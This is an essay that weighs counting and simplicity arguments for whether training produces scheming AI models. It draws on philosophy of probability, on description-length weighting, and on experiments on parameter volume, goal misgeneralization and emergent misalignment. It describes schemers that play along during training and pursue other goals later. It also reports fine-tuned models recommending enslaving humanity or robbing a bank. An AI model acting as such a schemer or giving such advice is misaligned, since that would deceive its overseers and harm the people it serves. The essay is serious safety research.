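Norton argues instead that someone who is completely ignorant should believe a claim and its negation to the same degree. Let P be "the model schemes for paperclips" and S be "the model is a schemer". P implies S, so P deserves no more belief than S. For the same reason, "not S" deserves no more belief than "not P". But S and "not S" deserve equal belief, and so do P and "not P", so all four must deserve the same belief. These degrees of belief can't be probabilities, because each would have to be 1/2. The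 probabilities of three or more mutually exclusive goals would then add up to more than 1, as with the colours of Keynes's book.

The three philosophers accept different parts of the reasoning that leads to the contradiction:

| | Both judgments of equal support are right | Equal support carries over | A claim that covers more deserves more belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | No | Yes | Yes |
| Novack | Yes | No | Yes |
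| Norton | Yes | Yes | No, only at least as much |

Norton's position fits Halpern and Koller's results best, since in both cases complete ignorance gives no number. But his state of ignorance is hard to use. He concedes that it is not additive and can't be updated on evidence in the usual way, so someone who started with it would need a different way to learn from experiments. *Principles of Indifference* (Eva 2019) notes that other philosophers try to rescue the principle of indifference by representing belief with many probability distributions instead of one. For someone who knows nothing about a model, the natural set is every distribution, and the probability of scheming again ranges from 0 to 1.

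White's defence is the only one of the three that allows counting, because it permits equal probabilities wherever the evidence really is equal. Norton agrees that we can assign them if we know enough to pick out the right division. The most plausible equalities are between schemer goals. We may have no reason to think that training favours paperclips over staples, since neither affects reward and a model can pursue either only later. We could then divide the schemers' probability among paperclips, staples and the rest, but we still wouldn't know their total probability. To find that, we would need an equality between a schemer goal and a non-schemer goal, such as paperclips over all time and gold coins during the episode. But we already know of a relevant difference between these two. Training directly rewards collecting the coins, and a model that wants paperclips collects coins only if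 it works out that doing so will help it make paperclips later.

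## Is there a natural way to divide goals?

Every rule that produces a number depends on how we divide goals, so anyone who wants a number has to argue that one division is better than the others. Some divisions are plainly worse. Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, asks how likely it is that a playing card in his pocket is the four of clubs. If we count each card as one possibility, the answer is 1/52. But we could also say that the card is a three, a four or something else, give each of these a third, and then give half of the four's share to clubs and half to the other three suits together. That gives 1/6, an answer hardly anyone would find tempting.

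In other cases neither division looks artificial, as with the sides and areas of the factory's plates. In Huemer's example, Sue takes between one and two hours to drive 100 miles. The probability that she took less than an hour and a half is 1/2 if all durations are equally likely, but 2/3 if all average speeds between 50 and 100 miles an hour are equally likely.

### Counting causes instead of effects

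Huemer proposes applying the principle of indifference to the variable that explains the others, a condition he calls the Explanatory Priority Proviso. Sue's speed explains how long the trip took, not the other way round, so on this view the principle applies to speed and the answer is 2/3. This holds even though we define speed in terms of time, because the proviso concerns what explains what in the world.

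In another of his examples, someone draws a marble from a bag of red, blue and green ones, switches a lamp on if the marble is red, and otherwise makes sure the lamp is off. The probability that the lamp is on is 1/2 if we count its states and 1/3 if we count colours. The second answer is clearly better, and the proviso explains why: the colour determines the state of the lamp.

An AI's goal might be like the marble. If the goal causes the behaviour, we should spread probability over goals and work out the behaviour from there. Counting behaviours instead would be like counting states of the lamp. Belrose and Pope call this view goal realism, and point out that it would protect the counting argument from their overfitting parody, which counts what networks might do on new examples.

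They prefer goal reductionism, the view that talk of goals is a way of sorting patterns of behaviour. An AI learns many rules of thumb that different situations trigger, and people may then find it convenient to say it has a goal. On this view the behaviour comes first, so the proviso no longer allows us to count goals.

Huemer describes the same reversal for laws of nature, where the probability depends on a philosophical dispute about what laws are. Suppose a process produces either A or B each time, and we have seen 98 As in a row. If laws govern events, we should spread probability evenly over the possible chances of A, and the next result has a 99 percent probability of being A. If laws merely summarise what happens, as the philosopher David Lewis held, then the events explain the laws. We should then spread probability evenly over the possible sequences of results, and the next result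 has a 50 percent probability of being A, just as it would if we had seen no results.

### Does an AI have a goal to count?

Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's proviso. Their case against goal realism is a fallback argument aimed at people who want to keep some form of the principle of indifference.

Some discussions of scheming assume that an AI has a "goal slot" separate from the machinery that achieves goals, so that if paperclips replaced coins in the slot, the same machinery would make paperclips. Belrose and Pope argue that this flexibility is inefficient. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that such a system has to keep information that is useless for its current goal but might matter for another, and can't take shortcuts that work only for the current goal. Training a whole network for one task generally works better than assembling it from reusable parts,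 so we shouldn't expect training to produce a goal slot by default.

The argument is strongest for a system that does one thing. Developers train general-purpose models on many different tasks, so those models need broadly useful knowledge anyway, and a user can switch them from planning a holiday to fixing code with one sentence. This weakens the argument, but it doesn't show that a slot exists, because a model could take on new tasks without having a place where its ultimate goal is stored.

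Belrose and Pope also argue that an explicit inner objective might tell us little. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for N plans for an operation, scores each with a classifier trained to estimate the chance of a malpractice lawsuit, and chooses the plan with the lowest score. The system's goal might seem to be avoiding lawsuits, but what it does also depends on which plans the language model tends to suggest. Making N enormous would turn up plans that happen to fool the classifier, such as one in which the staff clean the operating room for ever and never operate. It wouldn't produce a cunning plan to blackmail the administrator into cancelling all surgery.

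The example shows that the part of a system that we label its objective can be a bad guide to its behaviour, but not that it must be. The hospital system scores descriptions of plans, and its classifier has learned only what past lawsuits looked like. A system that predicted each plan's results and scored those would be less likely to choose endless cleaning. Belrose and Pope reply that any internal search must use something like a classifier's scores to choose among computations, so the same dynamics would apply. That seems plausible for weak predictors but much less certain for strong ones.

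One reader who otherwise found the essay important commented that doing away with goals is "terrible greedy reductionism". The phrase comes from Daniel Dennett, whose views on the mind Belrose and Pope cite, and it means explaining too much away too quickly. The complaint has some force. Suppose a woman buys a train ticket to Leeds, then exchanges it for one to York when she learns that her sister has moved there. Her desire to see her sister explains both purchases and predicts what she will do if her sister moves again. Her goal is therefore more than a label for past behaviour, even if it consists only of activity in her brain.

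Belrose and Pope have a more technical argument that behaviour is more basic than goals. An agent's goal can't change without some change in what the agent would do in some possible situation, and when one thing depends on another in this way, the other is usually more basic. But the temperature of a room can't change without a change in what some possible thermometer would show, and the temperature still explains the reading. They also concede that a reductionist might identify goals directly with brain states.

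That concession matters because even a goal realist who accepts the proviso probably shouldn't count goals. The closest case in Huemer's paper is an artificial brain in one of four million possible physical states, of which 100,000 are painful, 50,000 are pleasant and the rest are neutral. The probability that it is in pain is 2.5 percent, not the one third we would get by counting the three kinds of feeling equally, because its physical state determines how it feels. A network's parameter setting likewise determines its goal, if it has one, so we should count settings.

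We can go back further, since training produces the final setting from an earlier one. Developers fill a new network with random numbers drawn from a distribution they choose, so at that level we know the probabilities and don't need the principle of indifference. The probability of scheming is then the share of random starts, and of random choices made during training, that lead to a schemer. This share is well defined once we say what a schemer is, and a list of possible goals doesn't help us find it.

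### Many divisions at one level

Even if we ignore all this and stop at goals, the proviso doesn't determine which goals to count as one. Smithson makes this objection about laws of nature in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*. If we divide laws into deterministic, probabilistic and mere summaries, each type gets a probability of 1/3. If we first ask whether they are mere summaries, that type gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each. The alternatives are the same in both cases and none explains another, so the proviso favors neither division. It doesn't favor "paperclips" or "office supplies" either, since both are descriptions of goals.

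On behalf of the principle's defenders, Smithson suggests also requiring that we use either the finest cells at the chosen level or larger cells that each contain the same number of finest cells. We could then divide a deck into 52 cards or four suits, but not into "three of clubs" and "any other card". We could also count the twelve goals from the earlier list separately, which gives schemers a 75 percent share, but we could not divide them into schemers and non-schemers, because those groups contain nine goals and three.

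Smithson then describes a case where the condition isn't enough. A probabilistic law can give a result any chance from 0 to 1 at each moment, while a deterministic law either produces the result or doesn't. By the measure he uses, deterministic laws therefore make up 0% of the space of possible laws. If we spread probability evenly over that space, we become certain that the laws are probabilistic, merely because there are more laws of that type to imagine. He thinks this is obviously the wrong way to settle a dispute about the nature of laws.

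The strict counting argument has the same form. It favors scheming because a schemer's goal can be almost anything, while a non-schemer's has to track the reward closely. Smithson responds by requiring that the same feature vary in the same way across all the cells of a division, and he finds no division of the types of law that meets this requirement. The division of goals into schemer and non-schemer seems to fail it too, because non-schemer goals vary in how they follow what training rewards, while schemer goals vary in what the system would use power for.

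### Grue and other unnatural categories

Perhaps we could avoid counting goals at arbitrary levels of detail by using categories that mark real similarities. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how hard it is to say which categories those are. Suppose we call something "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before 2050, or if it is blue and no one examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If we expect the pattern to continue, we would predict that emeralds first examined after 2050 will be green if we use the category "green", but blue if we use "grue".

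Whether the definition of "grue" has to mention a date depends on which words we start with. Suppose "bleen" means blue if examined before 2050 and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if examined before 2050, and otherwise bleen", and would object that our word mentions a date. Goodman's answer was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more successful predictions. Lewis thought that some properties really are more natural than others. On his view, the most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, and others are natural to the degree that we can define them briefly in terms of those.

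An AI that wants coins until 2050 and paperclips after that has a grue-like goal, and it seems fair to give that goal less weight than a plain desire for coins. A schemer's behaviour follows the same pattern, since it pursues coins in training and paperclips later. But it may simply want paperclips the whole time, and that goal doesn't depend on a date. Whether a schemer seems unnatural therefore depends on whether we judge the naturalness of its behaviour or of its goal, which is again the dispute between reductionists and realists.

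It is also unclear which goals the test favours. Lewis's standard probably ranks "paperclips or staples" above "helpful", even though the first sounds like two things joined by an "or". Paperclips and staples are both small pieces of bent wire, while helpful acts include holding a door open, correcting an essay and refusing to lend money to a gambler. To define "helpful" in terms of physics, we would have to define people, what they want and what is good for them. Goodman's standard ranks "helpful" higher, because people use that category constantly.

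Whether a division of goals is natural presumably depends on how the network itself groups things. A network trained on a lot of human writing is likely to group things as people do, because this helps it predict what they write. A network trained only on video from a stationery factory might distinguish many types of staple and have no concept of helpfulness. Even if we knew how a network groups things, we couldn't assume that each group is equally likely to become its goal. The periodic table is one of the most natural divisions in science, but giving each element equal probability would put hydrogen at about 1 percent, when roughly 90 percent of the atoms in the universe are hydrogen.

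### Weighing goals by the length of their descriptions

Lewis's idea that natural properties have short definitions suggests giving more weight to goals with shorter descriptions. A goal that needs a description of K bits, where a bit is one yes-or-no choice, would get a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so each extra bit halves its weight. The schemer share would then be the total weight of the schemers' goals divided by the total weight of all goals.

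Suppose there is one non-schemer goal of 10 bits, and there are 1,024 schemer goals of 20 bits each.

| Goals | Number | Bits each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The non-schemer goal | 1 | 10 | 2⁻¹⁰ |
| The same goal split into 8 variants | 8 | 13 | 8 × 2⁻¹³ = 2⁻¹⁰ |
| Schemer goals | 1,024 | 20 | 1,024 × 2⁻²⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰ |

In a plain count, schemers have 1,024 of 1,025 goals, or 99.9 percent. Splitting the one non-schemer goal into eight variants lowers this to 99.2 percent. If a goal's weight halves with each yes-or-no choice needed to specify it, the schemer share is 50 percent both before and after the split. Specifying one of the eight variants takes three more choices, so each has an eighth of the original goal's weight, and together they have the same weight as the original.

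The variants' descriptions don't have to be equally long. If a goal splits into four variants that need one, two, three and three extra bits, their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of the original, which still add up to the whole. The total also stays the same for goals that we can split forever, such as making paperclips of ever more exact lengths. Each extra decimal place gives ten times as many goals, but each has a tenth of the weight on average, so a longer list of goals no longer gives one side an advantage.

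The method works because we assign weights to the most specific goals and add them up. If we instead weighted each cell by the length of its own label, the result would again depend on how we divided the goals. Suppose paperclips and staples are the only kinds of stationery, and "stationery" takes 10 bits to describe while "paperclips" and "staples" take 12 each. The merged cell would weigh 2⁻¹⁰, but its two parts would together weigh only 2⁻¹¹. Description length therefore supplies weights that make the choice of division irrelevant, but it doesn't identify the right division. The result then depends on where the weights come from.

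### Short in which language?

A description has to be in some language. Computer scientists define the Kolmogorov complexity of something as the length of the shortest program that produces it, and the length depends on the programming language. The standard reassurance is the invariance theorem. For any two universal languages A and B, which are languages that can express every possible program, there is a constant c such that for every x

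|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

where K_A(x) is the length of the shortest description of x in A, and K_B(x) is its length in B. The constant depends on the two languages but not on x. The proof is short. We can turn any program in A into a program in B by putting an interpreter for A, written in B, in front of it, and this adds the same number of bits each time. The same trick works in the other direction.

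A constant of 1,000 bits hardly matters if x is a file whose shortest description has a million bits, but it matters for goals, because the descriptions we want to compare are short. Suppose helpfulness takes 10 bits to describe and paperclips take 20 in language A, and the lengths are reversed in language B. The theorem allows this even if c is only 10. The odds of helpfulness against paperclips are then 1,024 to 1 in language A and 1 to 1,024 in language B, so the odds change by a factor of about a million. An interpreter for an ordinary programming language takes thousands of bits, so c can be much larger than 10, and the theorem doesn't rule out far bigger reversals.

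In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, Carlsmith raises this worry informally. He says it isn't clear to him when such constants matter, and he suspects many discussions assume "simplicity realism", the view that simplicity is something objective that different languages all measure imperfectly. He doesn't want to assume this, though he notes that different measures often seem to agree.

A commenter on *counting arguments in ai safety* imagines AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses program length to decide which hypotheses about the world are probable, with a slot for its goal. If we fill the slot with a random string of bits, favouring shorter strings, the commenter would bet at odds of 999,999 to 1 that the result won't want to build anime cat-girls. The post's author suspects that no encoding of goals is privileged, which would leave the probability undefined, but admits that some encodings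 look weirder than others and agrees with the gist. The bet seems safe, since only a strange encoding would give that goal a very short string. It is harder to say whether helpfulness is more probable than paperclips, because an encoding could give either goal the shorter string without being strange.

### Is "simple" another word for "likely"?

We can choose a language to fit any probabilities we assign to a list of goals, because there is a code in which a goal with probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits. A goal with probability 1/8 takes three bits. Someone who is sure that training produces helpful models can use a code in which "helpful" is short, and someone who expects schemers can use one in which "scheming" is short. Both can then say that the simplest goals are the most probable.

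Belrose and Pope base an objection on this. They say that if "simple" means having a short description in an efficient language, one that gives short codes to likely hypotheses, then "simplicity is simply another word for likelihood". Our intuition that paperclips are simpler than human values would then be no evidence about which goal is more likely.

Carlsmith calls this notion "trivial simplicity". In a town of a thousand people, all equally likely to be the murderer, "the murderer is a man" is simpler than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" only in the sense that it starts out more probable. Occam's razor uses a notion of simplicity that doesn't depend on probability, so it is a real claim that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

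The charge succeeds against anyone who has no independent notion of simplicity. Carlsmith's preferred notion is the number of parameters a network uses to implement an algorithm. This ties the language in which simplicity is measured to the network that developers train, and the claim that training favours simple goals, in this sense, could turn out to be false.

Carlsmith also tries to estimate how much simplicity a schemer could gain. If a trillion-parameter model devotes 1 percent of its capacity to 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each takes about a million parameters. But a schemer needs those concepts too, because it has to understand what its developers want in order to play along. It could save parameters only in specifying which concept is its goal, since some concepts may take more bits to pick out than others. If there are 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick out any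 one of them. At one parameter per bit, he estimates that a schemer could save at most 50 parameters, a twenty-billionth of the network.

He considers this saving very small, and it is small as a share of the network's capacity. But if each extra bit halves a goal's weight, a difference of 50 bits makes one goal about a million billion times as likely as another. Whether the saving is negligible or overwhelming therefore depends on how strongly training responds to it, which we can't learn from any measure of length.

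### Are counting and simplicity the same argument?

In a comment on the essay, which compared a long list of possible goals with the one-word list HELPFULNESS, Steven Byrnes calls counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin". His reason is the one Hubinger gave about programs, that a short specification leaves more bits free. If a model stores its goal in 100 bits of memory, a goal that takes 10 bits appears in 2⁻¹⁰ of the possible memories. Weighing goals by length also gives it a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, so the two methods are the same calculation.

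The equivalence holds for memories or whole programs, but not for a list that counts each goal once. In the table, the schemer share is 99.9 percent if we count goals and 50 percent if we count memories. If training always produced the simplest goal, the share would be zero, because the simplest goal, at 10 bits, belongs to a non-schemer. So anyone who uses the equivalence to defend the counting argument has to give up the original count.

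Another commenter on the same essay asked why a preference for simple goals doesn't favour the single simplest goal, instead of a random choice from a large collection. Byrnes replied that "pick the goal at random" is itself a simple specification, and that the simplest goal might be something like blackness, which would be badly misaligned. He says that if he had to explain to a friend why the simplest goal would be misaligned, he would use an intuitive counting argument that hardly any of the goals that might be simplest are ones we would want.

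The reader who made the lottery comparison also gave the example of a biased coin that has landed heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 60 percent. A defender replied that every such argument needs a measure, and claimed that under every reasonable, well-defined measure, the AI ends up caring about something other than human values. A count could not support a claim that strong. The claim is also about misaligned goals in general, most of which might not lead to scheming.

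Carlsmith keeps the counting and simplicity arguments apart, and he thinks the counting argument is strongest without any claim about simplicity. But he describes one way to connect them that makes the number of possible goals matter. Suppose training selects the concept that is simplest for the model to turn into a goal. Only a few concepts would produce a non-schemer that gets high reward, while a great many would produce a schemer, so the simplest one to use would probably produce a schemer. In his illustration, the model stores its concepts in a numbered list, with the developers' intended goal at place 12,634 and reward at 35,364. Any suitable schemer goal in the first hundred places would be simpler to use than either.

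How much the numbers help depends on how we divide goals. If all twelve goals from the earlier list are equally likely to be the least demanding, the probability that the least demanding one is a schemer's is 9/12, or 75 percent, the same as the schemer share of the list. If we split every schemer goal into ten variants and rank each variant independently, the probability rises to 90/93, or about 97 percent. If the variants of a goal always sit next to each other in the ranking, it stays at 75 percent. The variants of "paperclips" would probably sit close together, since they use the same concept, but whether paperclips and staples do depends on the particular network.

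Carlsmith also points out that if training selects very strongly for simplicity, it should produce a schemer with the simplest possible long-term goal, perhaps maximising hydrogen, even if training focused on gold coins and never involved hydrogen. He is sceptical of this prediction. One could reply that things which matter in training become simpler for the model to pursue, but that would also make gold coins and reward simpler to pursue, which strengthens the case for non-schemers.

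### The division in the question

A last proposal is to divide goals according to the question being asked. Someone deciding whether to release a model wants to know whether it schemes, so there are two cells, "schemes" and "doesn't scheme". Listing more goals doesn't change the number of cells, and the division separates models by exactly what matters to the decision.

But a question's two possible answers aren't necessarily equally likely, as we saw with "six" and "not six" on a die. We don't know how to correct the odds for goals as we do for a die, but they may still need correcting.

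The rule also fails when we ask two reasonable questions at once. Suppose developers train ten models, and we give each a probability of 1/2 of scheming. If we also ask whether any of the ten schemes, the rule gives that a probability of 1/2 as well. Both probabilities can be correct only if the ten models always scheme together or not at all. If one could scheme while another didn't, the probability that at least one schemes would be higher than the probability that a particular one does. We would have concluded, without any evidence about training, that the ten models never differ in whether they scheme.

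The division gives at most a starting point. If we start at even odds, the final odds equal the strength of the evidence. If what we observe is three times as likely from a non-schemer as from a schemer, the probability of scheming falls to 25 percent, which is Carlsmith's estimate. Someone who starts from the 75 percent in the list of twelve goals needs observations nine times as likely from a non-schemer to reach 25 percent. So the starting point matters when the evidence is weak, which is also when we have the least reason to trust the starting point.

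In a comment on *counting arguments in ai safety*, the commenter who proposed the cat-girl bet objects to starting at fifty-fifty on whether superintelligent AI kills us. The commenter says that some people start there and let each new safety technique raise the chance of survival, first to 95 percent and then to 99, and asks whether we should also start at fifty-fifty on cat-girls. The post's author agrees that we shouldn't, but would rather not start with any number. The commenter replies with another bet: you win a billion dollars if AI doesn't kill everyone and pay one cent if it does, imagining that you are safe either way. The commenter is right that anyone who would accept must have some probability in mind, but the bet is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance of survival above one in a hundred billion, so accepting it is compatible with almost any starting point.

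## How does neural network training weigh groups of goals?

Training a neural network produces a single parameter setting, which depends partly on the random starting parameters and usually also on the random order of the training examples. The weight of a group of goals is the total probability that training produces a network with one of those goals. Relabelling the group or splitting it into smaller ones doesn't change that total.

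Suppose 1,000 settings of a network's parameters fit the training data. With 900 of them, the model helps the user in every new situation. Each of the other 100 produces a different, unwelcome behaviour. Helping is one behaviour out of 101, so counting behaviours gives it a probability of about 1 percent. But if training is equally likely to end in any of the 1,000 settings, the probability of helping is 90 percent. Its total probability stays at 90 percent if we merge the 100 unwelcome behaviours into one, or divide helping into nine styles with 100 settings each.

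Training might favour some settings over others. If training is twice as likely to end in any given odd setting as in any given helpful one, the weight of helping falls to 900/1,100, or 82 percent. If it is ninety times as likely, the weight falls to 9 percent. So a group's weight depends on how many settings it has and how strongly training favours each of them. For parameters that vary continuously, researchers measure a group by its volume, the share of the space of possible settings that it takes up.

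### Does training follow volume?

The direct way to measure how much weight training gives a group of goals is to train a network many times from different random starting values and tally the results. For *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), researchers typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment, stopped each one when it got every training example right, and counted how often each pattern of answers to a fixed set of test inputs appeared. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, cite this work as evidence that SGD produces each behaviour roughly as often as randomly drawing parameter settings that fit the data would. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, object that the argument relies on strong assumptions, such as infinitely wide layers.

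Pakman and colleagues also recount a dispute that followed. In 2022 Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, that among the settings that fit the training data, those that do well on new data take up far more volume, so SGD is more likely to land in them. Two years later Peleg and Hein drew settings at random until one fit the training data, and the resulting networks did worse on new data than networks trained with SGD. But Yang and colleagues, using simulation methods from molecular physics, then found that in many cases most of the volume belonged to settings that did about as well as SGD's or better.

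Peleg and Hein could use no more than 32 training examples, because random guessing takes too long beyond that. Yang and colleagues used many more. So Pakman and colleagues studied the range in between, using networks in which every parameter is either 1 or −1, which makes the number of possible settings finite. Their smallest network has 75,958 parameters, and its number of possible settings has about 22,900 digits.

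Nobody can check that many settings one by one, so the researchers used a program that took a random walk through them, flipping a few parameters at a time. The program kept an estimate of how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy, and it was more likely to move to combinations it had estimated to be rare. Once it had visited all the combinations about equally often, its estimates showed how common each one is. The longest runs took several weeks.

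For each training set they then asked what test accuracy is most common among settings that get every training example right. These are their figures for the smallest network on a standard collection of handwritten digits:

| Training examples | Typical setting that fits | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% |

A function picked at random from all those that fit the training examples would classify about 10 percent of new digits correctly, since there are ten digits and fitting the examples doesn't limit its answers on new ones. Picking at random from the parameter settings that fit does much better, even with 30 examples. This supports the view Hubinger and Turner both reached, that a sensible count has to be over parameter settings. But SGD does better still, so counting settings doesn't give the right weighting either.

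In most of Pakman and colleagues' experiments, the gap between SGD and the typical setting narrowed with more data. On pictures of clothing, the widest network's advantage from SGD fell from 25.6 points with 30 examples to 14.9 and then 11.7 as examples were added. They conclude that the training algorithm's bias matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

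It isn't obvious whether scheming is a case of plentiful or scarce data. A large language model learns from an enormous amount of text, but hardly any of its training shows what it would do with a real chance to seize control. In small networks that classify images, SGD's own biases matter most when data are scarce. If that pattern carried over, those biases would matter most for scheming. That is a long extrapolation, though, and the researchers say they aren't trying to model large-scale training directly.

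A more basic problem is that the test images in these experiments come from the same source as the training images. A schemer would do as well on such a test as a training saint, so the accuracies in the table don't directly tell us the ratio between the two. Pakman and colleagues make a related point about the volume hypothesis. Whether a setting "generalises well" depends on the test we choose, not only on the setting and the training data. The term "schemer" has the same problem, because somebody has to specify the later situations in which a schemer would act differently.

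### The room around one network

For networks with ordinary parameters, Scherlis and Belrose estimate local volume, the size of the parameter region around a trained network in which it behaves almost the same. They change the network's parameters in many random directions and record how far they can go in each before its outputs differ from the original's by more than a small set amount. They use these distances to estimate the volume, which they express as the probability that a randomly initialized network would land in that region.

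For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, the probability of randomly sampling a network that behaves like the trained one is about one in 10^360,000,000. According to Scherlis and Belrose, that is about as likely as correctly guessing one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row. Training routinely produces such networks, so an outcome can be likely even if it occupies a tiny volume of parameter space. Its volume matters only relative to that of the other networks that fit the data.

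The comparison is difficult because the estimates are rough. The region around a trained network is typically very long in a few directions and narrow in most. A random direction nearly always meets the edge early, so the simplest version of the method gives a volume "millions of orders of magnitude too small". Scherlis and Belrose improve on this by favouring directions in which the network's behaviour changes slowly. The method is very unlikely to overshoot by much, so larger estimates are almost always closer to the truth, but Scherlis and Belrose still don't know how close their estimates are.

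*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) gives another reason for underestimates, which is that the method covers only the points reachable in a straight line from the trained network without leaving the region. The full region may be infinite, because rescaling neighbouring layers against each other leaves the behaviour unchanged. Scherlis and Belrose avoid infinite answers by measuring the region against the distribution of random starting parameters, in which very large values are very rare.

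Even a good estimate would cover only one neighbourhood, while the weight of a goal includes every neighbourhood in which a network has that goal. Some of these contain reordered copies of the same network, but others may contain quite different networks, which a method that starts from one trained network won't find.

The probability that training reaches a group of goals can also differ from that group's share of the volume. Scherlis and Belrose think it is probably false that training picks settings strictly in proportion to their volume. They find it more plausible that training chooses between separate regions of good performance this way, though not within them. They also suggest that some popular training algorithms, which adjust the step size for each parameter, partly cancel the advantage that simple behaviours get from their larger volume. If so, two companies could train the same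 architecture on the same data with different algorithms and have different chances of ending up with the same group of goals.

### Networks that fit the data and fail the test

Neural networks can represent solutions that fit the training data but fail on new examples, so an inability to represent them can't explain why trained networks rarely overfit. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope report an experiment that shows this. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks on a task with two possible answers and rewarded them for doing badly on a separate set of examples. These "poisoned" networks got nearly all the training examples right but scored below 53 percent on the test, where guessing gives 50. A network trained with ordinary SGD scored 98.5 percent, and many of the poisoned networks had parameters close to its own.

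The original paper, by Huang, Goldstein and others (2020), proposed that such bad solutions take up comparatively little volume. Scherlis and Belrose repeated the experiment on a network with 3.4 million parameters that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes. The finished poisoned network had a smaller local volume than the ordinary one, as they had predicted. For much of training, though, the poisoned network had the larger volume. It dropped below the ordinary network only after about 30,000 steps, around the time it began to do much worse on new images.

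So a kind of network can be easy to produce on purpose and still have a very small weight in ordinary training. Belrose and Pope use this to argue against inferring a bad result from the existence of many bad solutions. It is good evidence on that point, but weaker evidence about schemers. A poisoned network has a complicated task because it must get the training images right while failing on similar images it has never seen. A schemer behaves like a non-schemer on everything that resembles training, and the two could draw on the same knowledge. This experiment can't show whether a schemer's extra reasoning takes up as much room as a poisoned network's extra complexity.

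Researchers trained the poisoned networks to get certain examples wrong, and the failure spread to test examples that were not in the training data. The networks seem to have learned to fail on unseen examples in general, whereas a list of behaviours would count each wrong answer as a separate item.

### Coins, corners and keys

Experiments on video games give more direct evidence about what a network learns as a single goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, having learned something like "go right".

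Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agent pursue it far more reliably in new levels, and changing more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar result, in which agents that had seen coins only in the rightmost fifth of a level went on to collect them anywhere.

A commenter under Belrose and Pope's essay points out that this result is surprising if we count behaviours. In 20 new levels, each with a coin in the middle, an agent could run for the coin or past it in each level, which makes 2²⁰, or about a million, patterns of behaviour. Only one pattern goes for the coin every time. An agent could fit the 2 percent of changed levels and then follow any of the million patterns, but the trained agent came close to the one that always goes for the coin. For this network, "get the coin" appears to be one thing to learn, and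 "get the coin in these levels but not in those" appears to require more learning. The commenter says the change "fixed the problem", but the researchers claimed only a great improvement.

In other games, the network grouped goals in less convenient ways. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a region near the corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Another agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89 percent of the time, so its goal was tied to colour, not shape. In a third game, agents needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. After training in levels with few keys, they went out of their way to collect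 keys they had no use for.

We can explain each of these results after the fact, and Langosco and colleagues suggest that networks tend to learn stand-ins for the intended goal that are simpler or that come up more often in the game. But nobody could have predicted from a list of goals that 2 percent would be enough for coins and not for cheese. The weights came from the details of the network, the game and the training algorithm.

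The CoinRun agent also raises a problem for the idea that each model has one goal in one cell. It has an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is coming. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the actor carried on through it in all 114 cases in which the agent reached it, while the critic gave its highest estimate to the spot just before the wall. The actor had learned to go right, while the critic had learned to value getting to the wall. Sorting this agent by its goal therefore requires deciding which part's goal counts.

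The problem of how to divide up goals arises in Langosco and colleagues' definition. To decide whether an agent is pursuing a wrong goal or merely behaving badly, they compare how well its behaviour fits a goal-directed agent with how well it fits an aimless one. This comparison requires a starting probability for every possible goal. In a small grid world, they allow one goal per square, which is a natural choice there, but they admit that useful starting probabilities over goals are hard to define in general.

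A defender of the counting argument can say that none of these agents could have schemed. In the discussion of the essay, Steven Byrnes argues that for a system that understands its situation, every goal fits the training data, because scheming is the best way to pursue any of them. Randomising the coin's position doesn't rule out such goals. Byrnes adds that this kind of scheming is far beyond the CoinRun agents, and agrees that counting arguments would be negligible evidence if such scheming weren't possible for other reasons. The coin result is therefore evidence about misgeneralised goals and about whether networks learn in large or small units, but not about whether training favours schemers over non-schemers.

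The commenter who raised CoinRun also challenges the claim that every reasonable weighting favours misaligned goals. They ask why the same reasoning doesn't rule out image classifiers, or chatbots that follow instructions in other languages after instruction training in English. These systems work, so the weighting must favour the wanted behaviour at least some of the time, and anyone making a claim about "any reasonable" weighting has to explain those cases.

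### Does one kind of bad behaviour bring others with it?

The best-known case of a network learning more than its training examples showed comes from language models. In 2025 Betley and colleagues took a well-behaved model and fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) on examples of insecure code. When asked about unrelated matters, the model sometimes recommended enslaving humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Experts surveyed before the result was published found it highly unexpected, according to Turner, Soligo and colleagues in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. On a list of separate goals, "writes insecure code" and "wants to rule over people" are different items, and the training examples showed only the first.

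Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that training on wrong advice, not only on code, can make models broadly misaligned. This happened with wrong advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects, but not with correct advice on the same subjects. When a user asked a model trained only on bad advice about cars for ten ways to make money quickly, its list began with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

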